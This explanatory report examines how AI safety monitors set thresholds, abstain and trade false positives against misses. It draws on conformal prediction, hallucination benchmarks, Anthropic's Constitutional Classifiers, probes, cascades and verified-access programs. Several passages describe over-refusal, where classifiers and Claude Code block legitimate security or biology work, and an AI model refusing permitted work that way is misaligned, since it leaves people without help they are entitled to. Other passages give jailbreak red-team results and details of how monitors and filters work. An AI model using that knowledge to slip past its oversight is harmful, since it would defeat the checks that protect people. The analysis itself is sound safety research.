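Temperature has more influence when a monitor sorts requests into several classes, such as harmless, fraud, malware and weapons. The monitor divides its raw score for each class by the temperature T, raises e to the result, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Changing T never changes a request's most probable class, but it can change how requests rank by confidence.

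Suppose one request has raw scores of 3, 2.5, −5 and −5, and another has 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the top class gets a probability of 62% for the first request and 60% for the second. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are 73% and 87%. An operator who sends the less certain request to a reviewer would therefore send the second request at a temperature of 1 and the first at 0.5.

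This affects conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels and ensures that the set contains the true label at a rate the operator chooses. The operator needs labelled calibration cases and a measure of how badly a label fits a case, such as 1 minus the label's probability. With 200 calibration cases and a chosen rate of 95%, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate the misfit of the true label for each of the 200 cases, and rank the results from lowest to highest.
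2. Take the 191st value as the cut-off.
3. For a new case, include every label whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, the misfit of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 191 places is therefore 191/201, just over 95%. This holds even if the probabilities are uncalibrated or the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

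The 95% is an average over all cases, so when harm is rare, a monitor can exceed it by labelling every exchange "harmless". Operators may therefore want the rate to hold within each class, which they can achieve by calibrating each class separately. For a 95% rate, this takes at least 19 labelled cases per class.

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, studied how temperature affects adaptive conformal methods, which are designed to give harder cases larger prediction sets. Fitting the temperature for calibration made the sets more reliable at containing the correct label within individual classes, but it also made them larger. An operator can avoid part of this conflict by using one temperature for the probabilities that people read and another for the sets. When choosing the temperature for the sets, though, the operator must still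 balance their size against their reliability within classes.

Some operators would like a guarantee that the rate holds for every individual case, not only for each class. Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Barber, Candès and colleagues, in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), showed that no method can offer this in a useful form without assumptions about the data. If no two exchanges are identical, the calibration data has no second example of any particular exchange, so it can't rule out that exchanges exactly like that one are always harmful, or that they are always harmless. A method whose guarantee holds in both situations must include each label at least 95% of the time. An operator could do equally well by ignoring the exchange and listing every label 95% of the time.

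Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee that covers every possible group making up at least, say, 1% of cases. In general, no method can do much better than ordinary conformal sets built with an error rate of 0.05% instead of 5%, and such sets are usually very large. Guarantees for a short list of groups named in advance are much easier to provide, because the operator can collect calibration data for each group.

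### Trading coverage for accuracy

The monitor can't use a set that contains both "harmless" and "malware" to decide whether to block a request, so it abstains and sends the request to a person. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often the sets contain the true label, but in selective prediction, the study of systems that can abstain, it means the share of cases that the system decides.

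Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases. It is 99% confident in its answer for 500 of them, 90% confident for 300 and 60% confident for 200. If it abstains on the least certain cases first, lower coverage brings fewer errors:

| Coverage | Wrong decisions | Share of decisions that are wrong | Share of all cases decided wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 115 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 80% | 35 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
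| 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Plotting the error rate among decided cases against coverage gives a curve much like the ROC curve. Each setting is a point on the curve, and the curve's shape depends on how well the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat, and abstaining would create work without lowering the error rate.

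Abstention can partly resolve the original conflict in the example monitor. Suppose the monitor blocks exchanges that score above 3.09, passes those below 1.36 and sends everything in between to reviewers. It blocks 0.1% of harmless traffic and passes only 5 of the 100 harmful exchanges, so its automatic decisions meet both of the operator's requirements. But the reviewers receive about 87,000 exchanges a day, 49 of them harmful, and can read only 20,000.

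Raising the lower score to about 2.03 reduces the referrals to what the reviewers can read. The monitor and the reviewers together then catch at most 83 harmful exchanges, compared with 46 for the monitor alone at a threshold of 3.09. That is still short of 95, and overloaded reviewers will miss some of the 37 harmful exchanges they receive.

### Meeting a limit by deciding nothing

An operator might promise that a system will decide at most 5% of all cases wrongly. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that such a limit can be empty, because of a simple identity:

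share of all cases decided wrongly = coverage × share of decisions that are wrong

A system that never decides anything meets the limit. So does one that decides 5% of cases and gets every one of them wrong.

Li studied systems that match alerts about network intrusions to attack techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Analysts can process only 20 to 30 alerts an hour, but a wrong match can trigger the wrong containment procedure. Li's system builds a conformal set of techniques for each alert and acts only if the set contains exactly one, and otherwise an analyst takes over.

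Gemma-2 9B, one of the models Li tested, decided only about 10% of the alerts in a dataset called RT-IoT2022 and abstained on the rest. It matched 3.6% of all alerts wrongly, which is within a 5% limit, but 36% of its decisions were wrong.

The remedy is to require a minimum coverage as well. If the system may get at most a share α of all cases wrong and must decide at least a share ρ, then it decides at least ρ − α of all cases correctly, and at most α/ρ of its decisions are wrong. With a 5% error limit and a minimum coverage of 80%, it decides at least 75% of cases correctly, and at most 6.25% of its decisions are wrong.

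Abstaining doesn't make the underlying classifier more accurate. In the example of 1,000 cases, deciding only 800 leaves 35 of the 115 errors in automatic decisions and hands the other 80 to people, among the 200 undecided cases. Li proves that each of a classifier's errors either remains in the automatic decisions, goes to people, or is hidden by reporting broader categories, where confusing two techniques in the same category no longer counts as a mistake. In a test on 47,425 alerts, merging detailed attack types into broader ones hid only about one error, because the classifier's few mistakes were mostly between broader categories. Merging could hide many more errors if a classifier often confused similar techniques.

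### When no threshold decides enough cases

Requiring a minimum coverage can leave the operator with no feasible setting. Li's rule puts a technique in the set if its probability is at least a threshold τ, so the set contains exactly one technique when τ is above the second-highest probability and no higher than the highest. Each alert therefore has its own range of thresholds at which the system decides it.

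Suppose that half of all alerts have probabilities of 55% and 45% for two techniques, and the other half have 35%, 33% and 32% for three. The system decides alerts in the first half only if the threshold τ is above 45% and at most 55%, and alerts in the second half only if τ is above 33% and at most 35%. No threshold works for both halves, so coverage can't exceed 50%, no matter how many errors the operator accepts or how much calibration data is available.

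Li uses the term "singleton capacity" for the highest coverage that any single threshold can reach. Helly's theorem applies to alerts as it does to requirements, so if every two alerts had overlapping ranges, one threshold could decide every alert.

An operator can estimate the capacity before deployment without labelled data, because it depends only on the model's probabilities. With 200 alerts, the estimate is within about 19 percentage points of the true value with at least 90% confidence. That is precise enough to rule out a classifier that falls far short of the requirements, but not to decide a close case.

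This limit depends on the rule as well as the classifier. A system could instead accept the most probable technique whenever its probability exceeds a threshold, and with a low enough threshold it would decide every alert. Li compared the two rules using one model, Qwen-3 8B, on the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset with a 5% limit on errors. With the simpler rule, the model decided every alert and got 96.7% right, while with the conformal rule it got 95.9% of all alerts right. The simpler rule lacks the conformal guarantee, so its errors could exceed the limit if the calibration sample happened to be unrepresentative.

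Surprisingly, relaxing the limit can also make the conformal rule send more alerts to an analyst. Allowing more errors raises τ, and if even the most probable technique falls below τ, the set is empty and the alert goes to an analyst. For the same model and dataset, relaxing the limit from 5% to 20% reduced the share of alerts decided correctly from 95.9% to 78.0% and the share decided wrongly from 3.0% to zero.

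Li ran the method on 18 combinations of six open language models and three datasets. With a 5% limit, the system matched an average of 83.4% of alerts to the right technique automatically. Three combinations did much worse than the rest:

| Model and dataset | Coverage reached | Highest coverage within the 5% limit | Singleton capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, RT-IoT2022 | 11% | 12% | 80% |
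| Mistral 7B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 38% | 38% | 100% |
| Gemma-2 9B, CIC-IDS-2018 | 55% | 64% | 92% |

If the operator requires coverage of at least 50%, the first two combinations have no feasible threshold. Their capacity is high enough, but every threshold that gives this coverage also produces too many errors. The operator has to accept more errors or lower coverage, or find a better classifier. In the third combination, the only problem was the choice of threshold. Li chose another one using only the calibration data, and it raised coverage on new alerts from 55% to about 60%, with 3.6% of alerts decided wrongly.

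No combination failed the 50% requirement because of its capacity. In an earlier version of Li's analysis, a conventional classifier called LightGBM seemed to fail this way because it sent every alert to an analyst. Li then retrained it 20 times with different random seeds and the failure never recurred, so it was probably an accident of one training run. Each retrained version had a capacity of 100% and decided about 95% of alerts correctly.

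Capacity can still matter when the operator requires higher coverage. If the requirement were 90%, Gemma-2 would be ruled out on RT-IoT2022 at any error rate, because its capacity there is 80%. Li's alerts also involved only two to four techniques per dataset, out of more than 600 in the full catalogue. A model choosing among many similar techniques may produce near-ties more often, which would lower its capacity.

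A change in the data can also cut coverage to almost nothing while errors stay within the limit. When Li calibrated Qwen-3 8B on HIKARI-2021 and used it on CIC-IDS-2018, the model decided only 4.3% of alerts, all correctly, and passed the rest to analysts. An operator who tracked only wrong decisions would not have noticed the problem.

### Abstention and unequal accuracy

Abstention usually raises average accuracy, but it can make a system less accurate for some groups of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) with five datasets of images and text, where a model could learn a shortcut that worked for most cases but failed for a minority, such as using a person's gender to predict their hair colour. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups tended to widen, and accuracy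 in some groups fell.

A model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong about the people for whom the shortcut fails. Abstention removes the uncertain cases and keeps the confident ones, so it keeps many of these mistakes. Suppose each case has a margin that is positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong, and that grows in size with the model's confidence. The margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for a majority group and at −0.3 for a minority that makes up 10% of cases. If the model abstains whenever the margin is between −1 and 1, the results are:

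| | Accuracy deciding everything | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Minority | 38% | 29% | 34% |
| Everyone | 80% | 91% | 50% |

An operator who looked only at the bottom row would see a large improvement. Jones and colleagues prove that, when margins follow bell curves like these, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. The gap between the groups can widen even when both improve. With the minority's curve centred at 0.25, its accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but the gap grows from 24 to 27 percentage points.

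The researchers also trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for each group. This suggests that an operator should reduce the differences in accuracy between groups before letting the system abstain. Sending uncertain cases to people may help members of the minority whose cases are uncertain, but it doesn't help those whose cases the model gets wrong with high confidence.

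### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores best by always guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) shows that this holds whatever the model believes about the answer, and lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

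Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t in their instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. This is the same cost rule as for thresholds, but with the penalty stated explicitly in the test.

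Under the proposal, a model that abstains whenever its chance of being right is below the stated target gets the best possible score at every target. A doctor could therefore ask for 90% confidence and somebody planning a pub quiz could ask the same model for 50%, and neither would have to accept the other's setting.

This works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being right. Suppose that answers given with 90% confidence are correct only 70% of the time. At a 90% target, these answers lose an average of 2 points each, so the model would do better to abstain.

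Developers can also build abstention into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models with a reward for saying "I don't know" and varied the size of that reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.3, a model should answer only when it has more than a 30% chance of being right, so the reward works like a threshold. In the experiments, which included a set of mathematics problems, moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward still controlled a trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

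### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines accuracy as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate has a different denominator:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

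This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. In autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and about 57% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, so a high rate doesn't mean a model knows little.

The table below combines the leaderboard with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the published figures, which include a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones).

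| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, of all questions | Partial or no answer, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 50% |

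Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It answers more questions correctly, so its rate is calculated over a smaller and probably harder set of remaining questions. Anyone who read the rate as the share of answers that are false would rank the two models in the wrong order.

A system can also get a low rate by declining to answer. One that never attempted a question would have a rate of zero, just as a system that never decides anything meets Li's limit on errors. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. In an older version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

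Which model is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If one wrong answer cancels out fewer than about three correct ones, Fable 5.2 is the best of the four models in the table. If it cancels out more than about four, Argon is best, and Carbon is best in the narrow range between. Opus 5.5 is never best, because Fable 5.2 gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. These comparisons apply to the settings in the table. Fable 5.2 might do much better at a high penalty if it were instructed to answer only when confident. Carbon's rate falls from 11% to 4% when its effort setting changes from high to medium.

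Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This rewards abstaining over answering wrongly, which a test of accuracy alone would not, but it can also lower a model's score when the model answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%. Its wrong answers would still be 12% of all questions, but the share it didn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Its combined contribution to the ranking would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this flaw, because it counts correct and wrong answers separately.

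The trade-off between answering and abstaining has also improved. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as correct ones. Fable 5.2 now has a net score of 67, even though the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

Abstention alone can't explain all of the progress between models, because declining more questions can reduce the number of wrong answers but can't add correct ones. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher.

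## The view that better detectors and additional settings remove the conflict

GPT-6 Astra's progress came from a better model as well as from abstaining more. Engineers can make the same argument about a monitor whose requirements conflict. The conflict arises with one detector at one setting, and engineers can change both. A detector that better separates harmful from harmless exchanges can meet both a 95% catch rate and a 0.1% limit on false positives, which the example monitor cannot.

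An extra setting can improve the best available result and cannot make it worse, because the operator can always leave the setting at a neutral value and get the old monitor back. But additions also have drawbacks that the original requirements may not have covered, such as greater use of computing power, delay and loss of privacy.

### Judging a response together with its request

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers is the most detailed test of this argument. These filters learn from synthetic examples based on a list of rules called a "constitution". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions, all aimed at requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

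The oldest version has one classifier for the user's request and another that sees only the model's response. The second version replaces both with an exchange classifier, which first assesses the request alone, then keeps reassessing the whole exchange as the model writes its response. Seeing the request helps it judge the response, because a sentence that is harmless in answer to one request can be harmful in answer to another. The exchange classifier costs about 50% more to run.

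Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight test questions. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the oldest version and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The researchers had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference.

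Chance might explain why testers found so few vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. Even if the two systems had been equally robust, there was about a 25% probability that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be in that classifier. The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions taken together, which had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts. The corresponding probability is between 4% and 5%. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions and the payments to testers also changed between rounds.

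### Why the first of two stages can be loose

The third version is a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. This resembles abstention, except that the uncertain cases go to another classifier instead of human reviewers. In the example monitor, reviewers could read only 20,000 of the 87,000 uncertain exchanges a day, but a second classifier could process them all.

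The first stage can flag far more harmless exchanges than a normal filter because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal:

share refused = share escalated × share of escalated exchanges that the second stage flags

In the fourth version, which Anthropic built for production use, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%. If the first stage had refused everything it flagged, the system would have refused about 110 times as much traffic.

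In a two-stage cascade, the first stage has to flag exchanges liberally because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. If the first stage catches 99% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 96% of those it receives, the cascade catches 95%. If the first stage catches only 90%, no second stage can bring the total to 95%.

A cascade of this kind mainly saves money. In Anthropic's third version, the first stage costs about a third as much per exchange as the second, but the second handles only about 10% of the traffic, so the first accounts for roughly 77% of the total cost. This version has less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's computing cost, and testers found vulnerabilities in the two at almost the same rate. Much of the saving came from newer, cheaper classifiers. No one in the paid testing programme found a single jailbreak that worked on all eight questions,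 but experts outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

The first stage of the production version is a probe, which reads the language model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

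Training a probe to judge unfinished responses is difficult because each training label describes a whole exchange. Two responses may begin with the same harmless sentence, but only one may turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards assigning that shared beginning a 50% risk. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm, so training only slightly penalised a low score early in a harmful response. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

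On about 7,000 stored exchanges from jailbreak testing, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, partly because they disagreed more about which exchanges were suspicious than two ordinary classifiers did. For escalated exchanges, the production system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's.

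The example monitor shows how much this matters. Suppose that an operator averages several detectors, each as good as the original, and sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The correlation measures how closely the detectors' scores move together among exchanges of the same kind:

| Detectors averaged | Harmful exchanges caught, of 100, if scores are independent | If the correlation is 0.5 |
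|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 88 | 65 |
| 3 | 98 | 72 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 88 |

Averaging n such scores leaves the centres 3 apart but shrinks the variance from 1 to (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, where r is the correlation between scores. Three independent detectors meet both of the operator's original requirements. If the correlation is above about 0.4, no number of detectors can meet both, because averaging doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

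### What the four versions achieved

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system is better than the oldest version on all three measures, which supports the engineers' case. The two-stage cascade is also better than the exchange classifier on all three, though only slightly on the last two. Better engineering therefore removed two of the four options, but it left a trade-off between the other two. The production system refuses about 500 queries per million and the cascade about 360, so an operator who cares most about refusals would choose the cascade, while one who cares most about jailbreaks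 or cost would choose the production system.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that the original paper on Constitutional Classifiers reported in 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by 87%. They measured the 0.073% in the table on their own version of the older design, at the threshold they chose. Compared with that figure, refusals fell by about a third.

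Even an overall refusal rate of 0.05% can mean a much higher rate for some users. The researchers found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did. If life scientists sent 0.5% of all queries and received half of the production system's refusals, the system would refuse 5% of their queries.

### Training the model to suit its filter

Developers can also change the language model being monitored, and they often train it to produce responses that its filter is less likely to block. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) argues that this can push responses to just below the filter's threshold, where the filter makes most of its mistakes.

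Suppose the filter gives each response a score t that rises with risk. As t rises, the benefit of showing the response falls, while the benefit of blocking it rises or stays the same. The two benefits are equal at the best threshold. The filter shows responses below the threshold and blocks those above it, so it always gets the larger benefit, which is smallest at the threshold. The model should therefore produce responses that score well away from the threshold in either direction.

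Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the model with this reward:

reward = helpfulness + |t − 0.5|

The second term is the distance between the filter's score and its threshold of 0.5. A response earns more if the filter rates it clearly safe and passes it, or clearly harmful and blocks it.

Ball and Haupt trained four open models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with the Llama Guard 2 filter. A language model then graded what users would see after filtering. Helpfulness ran from 1 to 4, with a plain refusal at 1:

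| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model, and no model became significantly less helpful. The filter and its threshold stayed the same, so the gain came from changes in what the models wrote. Avoiding the threshold may not explain all of the gain, because the reward also included helpfulness, as scored by a separate model. Ball and Haupt's further tests suggest that the smallest model improved by learning the scoring model's preferences. The results also compare Boundary Guidance only with the original models, not with training a model to avoid the filter, which is the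 practice Ball and Haupt criticise.

The benefit for ordinary users may be small. When the researchers left out the helpfulness term and trained on the filter's score alone, the three larger models' helpfulness on harmless prompts rose by only 0.04 to 0.06 points. The smallest model began to refuse nearly everything, because refusals also score far from the threshold. With a weaker filter, the same training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10.

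Rewarding clearly harmful responses is also risky, since the filter may not catch them. One variant rewarded models for answering unsafe prompts in more obviously harmful ways, so that the filter could block the responses more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all four.

A low threshold could cause a similar problem. If an operator used the main formula with a threshold of 0.01, a perfectly safe response would earn at most 0.01 from the second term, while a clearly harmful one could earn 0.99. The operator would have to rescale the reward to avoid favouring harmful responses.

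### One strictness dial for different harms

Other conflicts arise because the operator has too few settings. A monitor may look for both insults and help with weapons, but a single setting for the probability of harm doesn't account for how severe each harm would be.

Suppose an operator thinks letting through an insult is as bad as one false alarm, and letting through help with a weapon is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. By the cost rule, the monitor should block a possible insult above a 50% risk and possible weapons help above about 0.1%. If one response has a 30% chance of being an insult and another has a 1% chance of helping someone build a weapon, the monitor should pass the first and block the second. But any threshold on probability alone that blocks the second also blocks the first.

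Separate thresholds for the two harms solve this. The operator could also multiply each probability by the severity of the harm and set one threshold on the result. That works for a single operator, but not if a school and a crime novelist must use the same setting. The school can block more insults only by also blocking more chemistry questions. Ball and Haupt leave the severity and type of harm to future work, and suggest training a model against several classifiers at once.

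Some guard models (the classifiers that screen what goes into and out of an AI product) accept a written policy along with the text they judge. An operator can use the policy to describe which harms matter and which exceptions to allow. This gives the operator much more control than a single adjustable setting, but only if the model follows the policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tests guard models of this kind with one broad policy and lists the ability to follow different policies as something future tests should measure.

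### Do safer guards still block more?

A guard model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. Researchers have therefore built tests for over-refusal, including XSTest in 2023 and OR-Bench in 2024. The guards that caught the most harm also blocked the most harmless requests, which would not happen if better detectors were removing the conflict.

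Artificial Analysis compared guard models on 7,232 prompts from three public datasets, including XSTest. NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested, was its partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Some guards caught more harmful prompts than others but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis concludes that no guard is best for everyone, and suggests that a social platform lean towards allowing more and a clinical tool towards blocking more.

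This shows that the trade-off persists among available guards, but not how much of it comes from the detectors. Artificial Analysis recorded only a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" for each prompt, so each guard has one point on the ROC graph for each dataset. A guard that catches more unsafe prompts than another but also blocks more safe ones may differ only in being stricter. Comparing the guards' full curves would show whether one is better, but that requires scores instead of verdicts.

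The headline measure, the average F1 score across the three datasets, is also hard to apply to real traffic because F1 depends on precision, which depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 score of 92% on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and 70% on ToxicChat, another of the datasets, where about 7% are toxic. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, its F1 score would be 0.4%.

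Additional checks can also slow a product down. Artificial Analysis notes that a system can often check a request while the main model starts work, but it may have to hold back the response until a second check finishes.

### Using who is asking

A monitor's threshold can also depend on who is making the request. Suppose a company verifies some users, and one in a million of their exchanges is harmful instead of one in 10,000. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the cost rule gives the example monitor a threshold of 3.80 for verified users and 2.27 for everyone else. The monitor then flags 0.007% of verified users' harmless exchanges instead of 1.2%. As with separate raw thresholds for two languages, the operator applies the same standard of risk to both groups, but membership of the verified group depends on evidence about the person.

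Anthropic and OpenAI both use this approach for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
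| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, developing offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. Verification also doesn't remove all false positives, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block work that a tier allows.

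OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels in May 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) illustrates them with two requests. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, but the version for verified defenders wrote it. The verified version refused to try the demonstration on a live system, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, tried it. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to allow more requests rather than to be more capable. The levels therefore differ mostly in how strict they are, and the user's identity determines which one applies.

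OpenAI and Anthropic at first set different limits on who could use their cybersecurity models. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's wider access with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview, then its strongest cybersecurity model, to only about 40 organisations. By October, individual researchers could apply to Anthropic for newer Mythos models through Defense Access.

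Access for biologists has developed more slowly. In August 2026, Fable models still blocked professional biology queries. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says the company was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. The programme offers less restricted access only to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

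Companies can also reduce false positives by allowing all users to do more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of September's 60% improvement in cybersecurity to such a change. All users may now use the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop ways to exploit them. That part of the improvement doesn't show that the detector got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

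### Who pays for the extra settings

Critics can object that verified access only moves the conflict, because users get fewer wrongful blocks but have to wait, prove their identity and give up some privacy. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) makes this complaint from experience. A product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work.

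The engineer objected to waiting days for approval, showing an identity document and losing any exemption from data retention. The last objection is only partly right, because although Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain data, organisations with an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. The engineer instead used an open model, GLM 5.3, to confirm and fix the problem, and pointed out that criminals can use such models without anyone's approval. That argument is strong for tasks that open models already do well, as in this case, but weaker for abilities that only the most capable restricted models have.

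Verification suits people whom the safeguards often block. If an application takes an hour and wrongful blocks waste ten minutes of a penetration tester's day, the tester recovers the hour after six working days, provided the application is approved. A programmer who is blocked once a year has little reason to apply. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes such a block after asking Claude Code for interesting uses of new options in git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code. Only a better detector, or a looser setting for everyone, helps people who are rarely blocked.

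Anthropic responded to the privacy objection with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began to introduce in the autumn. Customers store their data on cloud infrastructure they control, and by default they carry out any human review themselves. This keeps confidential work away from Anthropic's staff. It also means a customer's employees judge whether their colleagues have misused the model, which may work well against a rogue employee but not against a dishonest organisation.

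Verification is a kind of monitor, with its own misses and false positives. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for access and ten of them are attackers. If the checks reject nine of the ten attackers and 5% of everyone else, attackers go from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 approved users. The checks also turn away about 500 legitimate applicants. The one attacker who gets through faces weaker safeguards on every later request, so the company still has to watch for misuse.

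Identity documents and professional credentials give reviewers evidence that no classifier can find in a single message, but they show who someone is more reliably than what that person intends. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Their profession alone would not have distinguished them from the researchers a life-science programme is meant to serve.

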